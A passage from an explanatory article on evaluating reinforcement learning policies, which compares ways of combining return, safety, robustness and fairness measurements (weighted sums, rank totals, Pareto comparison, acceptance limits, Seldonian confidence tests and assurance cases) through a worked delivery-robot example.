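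These scenarios provide limited evidence about fairness. The score also covers manipulation and privacy, so a low value does not show that a system discriminates. There are only 18 scenarios, and the median system passed 7. If they were a random sample of such situations, the 95% interval for its true pass rate would be about 17% to 64%. The scenarios also test whether an agent agrees to discriminate when asked, but do not compare how it treats different groups when nobody mentions those groups.

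The group return gap would measure that directly. An evaluator could give an airline agent pairs of identical refund requests from customers whose names suggest different backgrounds, then compare how often it pays, how much it pays and how many extra documents it asks for. This comparison uses the agent's tool calls, so the politeness of its messages does not affect the result.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refund rates of 80% and 75%, such a test would need about 1,100 independent requests per group. Comparing matched pairs could reduce this number if the agent tends to decide both requests in a pair the same way. The evaluator should also vary the wording and type of request, since 1,100 copies of one request would show only how the agent handles that request.

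## Combining the measurements in one evaluation

Someone who has measured return, safety, robustness and fairness still has to decide which policy to use, if any. Suppose a city wants a robot to deliver parcels in two neighborhoods, and tests of three policies give these results:

| Policy | Return | Violation rate | Return retained under noise | Worst-to-best group ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 4% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
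| B | 0.80 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Return is scaled so that 1 is the best attainable, and a violation is an episode in which the robot bumps into someone. The last column is the average return in the worse-served neighborhood divided by the average return in the better-served one, so 1 means equal service.

C is the best policy on three measures, but it serves one neighborhood less than half as well as the other. A and B are equally robust and equally fair, so the choice between them depends only on how much return the city would give up to avoid violations.

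### How the scale decides an average

The usual aggregate score is a weighted sum:

$$S = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a measurement, $u_i$ converts it to a score between 0 and 1, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Three of the columns can go into the formula unchanged. The violation rate needs a conversion because lower is better. The simplest one is 1 minus the rate. Another divides the rate by 5% before subtracting it from 1, so that a policy with violations in 5% of episodes scores 0. The table shows the equally weighted averages for both conversions and for a stricter one that reaches 0 at 2%.

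| Safety score | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − rate | 0.853 | 0.835 | 0.786 | A |
| 1 − rate/5% | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.763 | B |
| 1 − rate/2%, but at least 0 | 0.613 | 0.713 | 0.725 | C |

Each policy wins once, although the measurements and weights never change, because the conversion determines how much return a violation is worth. One percentage point of violations counts as much as 0.01 of return in the first row and 0.20 in the second. B has 0.10 less return than A but 3 percentage points fewer violations, so it beats A whenever a percentage point counts for more than about 0.033 of return. Using equal weights settles this trade-off without anyone having discussed it, even though equal weights sound neutral.

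A weighted sum also assumes that the measures are independent, meaning that an improvement in one is worth the same whatever the others are. This is often false. A low violation rate is worth little in a robot that never leaves its base. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, call the assumption a major limitation and suggest the Choquet integral, which gives weights to combinations of criteria as well as to single ones. With only two scores, it is

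$$x_{\min} + \mu\,(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$$

where $\mu$ is the weight of the higher-scoring criterion on its own, and the two criteria together have a weight of 1. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.2 for both safety and fairness, and the city uses the 5% safety scale. B then scores 0.80, C 0.50 and A 0.32, while their ordinary averages on these two criteria are 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50. The Choquet integral thus penalizes policies that are good at only one of the two. However, somebody has to choose the weights, and four criteria already require 14 of them. Mattioli and colleagues describe their own aggregation step as unfinished.

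### Adding up ranks

An evaluator can avoid conversions by ranking the policies on each measure and adding up the ranks. C comes first three times and last once, for a total of 6, while A and B have 9 each if tied policies share the average rank. C wins because last place on fairness adds 3 to its total whether the group ratio is 0.79 or 0.40.

Rank totals also depend on which other policies are in the comparison. Suppose the city adds Policy E, which has a return of 0.85, a violation rate of 5%, 75% as much return in the worse-served neighborhood, and 70% of its return retained under noise. E is worse than A on every measure, so nobody would choose it. But its return is between A's and B's, so adding it pushes B down to fourth place on return. This breaks the tie between A and B, and A now wins with a rank total of 9 to B's 10.

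*Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues, 2025) used rank totals to compare eight algorithms for controlling a simulated epidemic. The simulation covers a community of 1,000 people for 100 days, and each week the agent sets the timing of lockdowns and vaccination drives. All eight are versions of two standard algorithms, DDPG and TD3. In a scenario where 80% of people could get a highly effective mask, TD3 came first, ahead of NR_BN_TD3, a variant that accounts for uncertainty in states and actions.

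| Measure | TD3 | NR_BN_TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward in training | 2.85 | 2.94 |
| Median reward in test runs | 2.81 | 2.91 |
| Test sequences ending in the best state | 35% | 100% |
| Possible states visited in training | 29% | 11% |
| Coverage of states and actions in training | 69% | 46% |
| Published rank total (lower is better) | 9 | 14 |

In the best state, fewer than 5% of people are mildly ill, fewer than 5% are in the hospital, and fewer than 5% of households are in severe financial trouble. NR_BN_TD3 always reached this state and earned more reward than TD3. TD3 ranked first because it explored more during training. Exploration may help explain how an algorithm learns, but it doesn't benefit the people who live under the finished policy. Without the two coverage measures, TD3 would come fourth. The published rank totals also don't match the published values, which imply a total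 of about 14 for TD3 instead of 9, although it still comes first.

Gaur and colleagues then added four reliability measures that Chan and colleagues proposed, and took the similar final ranking as support for their method. But the new total includes the old one, so some agreement was to be expected. Two of the four reliability rankings are also exact opposites, so they cancel out.

### Scores from expert judgment

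Some properties have no agreed measure, and evaluators can ask experts to rate them instead. In *Benchmarking Trust* (2024), Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues propose the FRIES Trust Score, named after fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. For each aspect, a rater picks one to three risks and gives each risk three ratings from 0 to 10, where higher is better. $O$ measures how unlikely the problem is to occur, $S$ how minor its effects would be, and $D$ how likely someone is to detect it. The score of a risk is

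$$\sqrt[3]{O \cdot S \cdot D}$$

The rater averages these scores within each aspect and combines the five aspects in a weighted sum. Multiplying three ratings and taking the cube root makes a single low rating count for more than it would in an ordinary average. Ratings of 1, 9 and 9 give 4.3 instead of 6.3. But multiplying does not remove the problem of scales. If the city multiplied its four scores and took the fourth root, A would still win with the first safety scale and B with the second.

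Ten machine learning researchers used FRIES to rate three datasets and three models. The highest average, 6.89, went to LARa, a dataset of warehouse movements whose subjects had all signed consent forms. The lowest, 3.12, went to DukeMTMC, a dataset of people filmed on a university campus without their knowledge, which its creators have since withdrawn. The raters disagreed most about DukeMTMC, and two of them gave it a 5. Their safety ratings for YOLO, a program that detects objects in images, covered nearly the whole scale. Several raters found it hard to tell a 4 from a 5.

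Rutinowski and colleagues intend a rating of 0 to mean that nobody should trust the model or dataset as a whole. In their published algorithm, however, a 0 affects only one aspect, so a model that is perfect on the other four would still score 8 out of 10. FRIES also defines safety as the protection of confidential data and models, and the six rated items do not include a reinforcement learning agent. Such ratings could supplement test episodes, for example by covering the quality of documentation, but they do not measure how often a robot hits people.

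### Ruling out policies that are worse on everything

Pareto comparison doesn't need weights or conversions. As in FairTest's search, one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The city can discard E because A dominates it. Pareto comparison leaves A, B and C because none of them dominates another.

With many measures, usually neither policy dominates the other. If two policies' results on $k$ measures were independent and random, one would dominate the other with probability $2^{1-k}$, which is 12.5% for four measures and 0.2% for ten. Sampling error makes dominance even less common, because a tiny chance advantage on one measure is enough to keep a policy from being dominated, even if it is clearly worse on all the others.

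### Priority orderings and acceptance limits

A priority ordering, also called a lexicographic ordering, ranks policies on the most important measure and uses the next one only to break ties. If the violation rate comes first, C wins. If the group ratio comes first, A and B tie, and B wins on violation rate. The rule assumes that no gain on a lower measure can make up for any loss on a higher one. Measured values rarely tie exactly, so the lower measures seldom affect the choice, and the decision can depend on very small differences. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 0.5% and 1% requires about 4,700 episodes per policy.

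A more practical version treats all policies that reach a set threshold as tied on that measure. *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* (Mannion, Heintz and colleagues, 2021) suggests this for keeping the probability of harm within safe bounds. With a threshold of 2% for violations, B and C tie. B then wins if the next measure is the group ratio, and C wins if it is return. The Safety Gym ranking works this way, with the cost budget as the threshold and return as the second measure.

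Acceptance limits set a threshold for each measure where failure would be unacceptable. If the city requires a violation rate of at most 2% and a group ratio of at least 0.7, only B passes. A good result on one measure cannot make up for failure on another, so A is rejected for its violations despite its high return, and C for its unequal service despite its low violation rate. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason.

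Limits can also reject every candidate, whereas a ranking always puts one first, even when all of them are bad. With a minimum group ratio of 0.85, all three policies would fail, and the city would know that it needs a better one. If several policies meet the limits, the city can choose the one with the highest return.

This approach assumes that the thresholds mark a real difference in acceptability. A policy with a violation rate of 1.9% passes and one with 2.1% fails, although they are almost equally dangerous. Once a policy is below the limit, further improvement on that measure does not count in its favor. By choosing B over C, the city gets more equal service but accepts a lower return and about 10 violations per 1,000 episodes instead of 5. Some residents could reasonably object. The trade-off between performance and fairness remains, but the limits show what to fix, and retraining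 C to serve both neighborhoods might be better than settling for B.

As with the definition of fairness, the city should set the limits before it sees the results, so that the company that sells A cannot argue for a violation limit of 5%.

### The case for keeping objectives separate

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues against combining objectives in the reward from the start, which a designer might do because the city has to weigh its objectives anyway. The paper responds to the claim that maximizing a single reward number is enough to produce intelligence, but most of its arguments also apply to evaluation.

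One argument against using a weighted sum is that it can never select some reasonable policies. Suppose Policy D is as robust and as fair as A and B, with a return of 0.82 and a violation rate of 2%. Neither A nor B dominates D. But if the city used A for a third of its deliveries and B for the rest, it would get an average return of 0.833 with the same 2% violation rate. So if the score changes linearly with each measure, A or B scores higher than D whatever positive weights the city chooses. Yet under the acceptance limits, D is better than B, because both meet the limits and D has the higher return.

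Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a single number cannot represent a strict priority ordering. Separate objectives also make an agent more flexible, because one that has learned about each objective can adapt quickly when preferences change. Separate measurements give an evaluator the same flexibility. If the city changes its limit on violations, it can apply the new limit to the original table, but nobody can recover B's violation rate from an average of 0.835.

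The argument about D applies to linear weights, but not to all single-number scores. A safety score that stays level up to a violation rate of 2% and then drops sharply would rank D above both A and B. For a finite list of policies, an evaluator can express any ranking as scores, even a strict priority ordering, by numbering the policies from worst to best. Expressing a strict priority ordering as scores is impossible when the measures can take any value on a continuous scale.

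Bowling and colleagues prove that a single reward function, with a suitable discount function, can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Two of these axioms are especially relevant to strict priorities and acceptance limits.

The continuity axiom requires that if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Let X be a delivery without an injury, Y no delivery and no injury, and Z an injury. Someone who gives injuries strict priority would prefer Y to any gamble that includes Z, however unlikely Z is, which violates the axiom. They would never let the robot out, and few people would keep that priority once they saw this consequence.

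The independence axiom requires that a preference between two options stays the same when both are mixed with a third option in the same proportion. Acceptance limits can violate it. The city rejects A because its violation rate is 4%. Suppose the robot stands idle in a safe place on half of all days, whichever policy the city chooses. A's overall violation rate falls to 2% and its return to 0.45, while B's fall to 0.5% and 0.40. A now meets the 2% limit and has the higher return, so the city's preference reverses. The reversal makes sense if the limit is the total amount of harm the city will tolerate, but it is a mistake if the limit is meant to express how bad each violation is.

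Supporters of separate objectives also accept that a decision requires a rule. Mannion and colleagues, who include Vamplew, write that when no policy dominates, someone has to choose according to the designer's or user's preferences. They suggest representing these preferences with a utility function, and mention a traffic control problem with 11 objectives in which researchers estimated such a function by asking experts to compare pairs of outcomes. Both sides can therefore agree that the evaluator should record every measurement separately and combine them only when making the decision.

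The rule should specify whether it applies to each run or to the average over runs. A robot that serves only the north of the city one day and only the south the next is fair on average but unfair every day. Mannion and colleagues recommend applying the utility function to single runs when safety matters most, as in choosing a medical treatment, and to averages when fairness depends on many decisions, such as a series of government budgets.

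### Algorithms that can refuse to return a policy

Acceptance limits concern a policy's true performance, but the city has only estimates. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), make this uncertainty part of the training algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

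$$P\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures undesirable behavior, with positive values being unacceptable. For the city, $g$ could be the violation rate minus 2%. The user chooses $g$ and the accepted probability of error $\delta$. A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
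2. Use the first part to find a candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the test in step 3.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on $g$ for the candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most 0. Otherwise, return the message "no solution found".

The test needs separate data because the algorithm chose the candidate for its good results on the first part, and those results are partly luck. The test can also reject a good policy when data are scarce. If B has 5 violations in 500 test episodes, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 2.1%, and the algorithm finds no solution. With 10 violations in 1,000 episodes, the measured rate is the same but the bound is 1.7%, so B passes.

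UMass' web page *AI Safety* explains that an algorithm must be able to refuse because users can ask for the impossible, such as several definitions of fairness that cannot all hold at once, or near-certainty from very little data.

Each constraint has its own $\delta$, a rule already in the early version, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017). If the city sets $\delta = 5\%$ each for violations and the group ratio, the definition alone allows up to a 10% chance of returning a policy that breaks at least one limit. The separate test keeps this chance at 5% or less, for the same reason that an evaluator who requires a pass in every condition needs no Bonferroni correction.

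### Experiments with grades and insulin

In the first experiments in the 2019 paper, which don't involve agents, Thomas and colleagues used data on 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grade averages from nine entrance exam scores. Three standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a difference of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Two Seldonian versions kept the difference within 0.05 points, with a probability of about 95%.

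In another experiment, the algorithms predicted whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. Users of the Seldonian algorithm can type in a definition as a formula, such as a maximum difference of 0.1 between the false negative rates for men and women. The Seldonian algorithm reliably enforced all five definitions, while two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each failed on at least one.

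The reinforcement learning experiment used a simulator of human metabolism. The policy determines how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal, and each day is an episode. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The algorithm started with records from an existing policy and used importance sampling to estimate how other policies would perform. The constraint required that a new policy not cause more low blood sugar.

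A standard algorithm often returned policies that increased the prevalence of low blood sugar, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials, and it found improved policies with one to five months of data. If the trials were independent, its failure rate is at most about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but only for conditions like those in the simulator.

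In this experiment, a policy counted as safe if it was no worse than the existing policy. If the existing policy already causes too much low blood sugar, a new policy can meet this constraint and still be dangerous. The framework also does not prevent harms that the user never thought of. The researchers call some of the algorithms quasi-Seldonian because they rely on approximations such as Student's t-test, which may be inaccurate when severe harms are rare.

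### Later uses of the confidence test

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They used human comparisons of answers to train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They then trained each language model to be helpful under a deliberately strict limit on harm, and required it to pass a test on separate prompts before release.

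With an accepted error of 10%, the algorithm returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. This only just supports the claim, because even 30 independent successes would give an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, and these trials were not independent because they reused the same data. Every candidate also passed its test, so the experiment does not show how well the test catches unsafe models.

The guarantee applies to the average score from the harm model, so it depends on how accurately that model scores harm. An acceptable average can also include some very harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, which would not be true if people deliberately looked for harmful answers.

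A failed test leaves the user with the old policy, even if a small change to it would have been safe. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, offer a compromise between the old policy $\pi_0$ and the new policy $\pi$. They limit how much more likely the new policy may make any action:

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} \le \beta$$

A very small $\beta$ gives nearly the old policy, and a very large one gives nearly the new policy. The method uses data from the old policy to choose the largest $\beta$ that keeps the expected harm within the user's limit, after checking all smaller values. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit sometimes improved results, because the agent wasted fewer tests on molecules that nobody could make. The method could help the city if it already used B and wanted some of A's higher return without all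 of A's violations.

### Assurance cases

Even a policy that passes every confidence test may be unsuitable. The collision detector may miss light bumps, the 2% limit may be too high for a street with a school, or people may be unable to stop the robot in an emergency. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence. In the city's assurance case, B's violation rate would support one claim, and tests of the collision detector and the emergency stop would support others.

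Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapt this method to reinforcement learning. They worry that people who write an assurance case look mainly for evidence that confirms its claims. Their framework, SAFE-RL, therefore uses questions, and developers have to support every answer with evidence. It has 17 questions under three goals:

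- Readiness for the real world, including varied training scenarios and the ability to cope with unexpected conditions.
- Risk management, including the detection of danger during use and automatic overrides.
- Human control, including the ability to intervene and to investigate failures afterwards.

Each question relates to one or more of four properties: robustness, safety, generalizability and transparency. The first three come from the survey by Xu and colleagues. Neither that survey nor SAFE-RL includes fairness among its main properties.

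Three developers tried the framework on their own projects. The paper's abstract describes all three as drone applications, but one of them involves ground vehicles:

| Application | How does the system detect unfamiliar or hostile situations? | What does a human overseer see? |
|---|---|---|
| Drones avoiding obstacles and each other | It measures how far observations are from the training data and raises alerts | Proposed paths, distances between drones, and errors |
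| Drones saving battery power and planning routes | The developer had no complete answer and assumed that the drone would have a detector | Possible paths, with confidence and risks |
| Control of small ground vehicles | An algorithm detects the adversary | Not applicable, because only the trainers oversee the vehicles |

These answers show that the questions can reveal gaps, such as the missing detector in the second project. But the published table marks that answer with a check, and the first project's answer describes a planned display that the system "will provide". An independent reviewer should ask for test results before accepting either answer as evidence. Two of the three developers co-wrote the paper and the third helped refine the framework, so the trial does not show how well outsiders could use it.

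Other methods help decide what the case must cover. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a process for building the argument in stages throughout development. *RL-STPA* (2026) starts from possible accidents. Analysts divide the task into subtasks, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how these could lead to a loss. They then change the training and repeat the analysis until the remaining risk meets the project's criteria. The paper demonstrates the method on a drone that must navigate and land.

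An assurance case can include evidence that does not fit into a table of scores, but it has no formula for deciding whether the evidence is sufficient, so two reviewers can read the same case and disagree. Acceptance limits make part of that judgment explicit, and the case can explain why the limits are appropriate.

### Safety, robustness and fairness on one agent

CPS Research Group's *Trust to Train and Train to Trust* proposes a "trustworthiness vector" for agents that train people for emergency response and maritime navigation. The vector would contain measures of safety, robustness and fairness, as well as how accurately the agent trains different people. The group plans to use formal methods to calculate how many tests a probabilistic guarantee requires, and automated testing to find failures and measure their severity.

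The project description contains no results. It also defines safety, robustness and fairness from the perspective of the organization that uses the training agent, which the trainees may not share. For example, the organization might consider it fair to give the most promising trainees more practice, but the other trainees might disagree.

Evaluations with published results often cover only two of the three criteria. *CORE-RL* covers safety and robustness, and the Medicaid study covers safety and fairness. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* comes closer to covering all three, because it scores the same language-model systems on robustness, safety and social-ethical alignment, but it does not compare how they treat different groups. None of these studies fully evaluates one trained policy on all three criteria, though others may.

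Even a vector with one number per criterion can miss failures that appear only in combination. The city's table has this weakness, because return is the only measure it reports under noise. Suppose the full results for B are as follows:

| Condition | Return in the north | Return in the south | Average return | Group ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Noisy sensors | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

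B retains 75% of its average return, as in the original table, but its group ratio under noise is well below the limit of 0.7. If the robot's sensors are often this noisy, the city has no acceptable policy. It could buy better sensors, retrain B with noisy observations, or use the robot only in conditions where B meets both limits.
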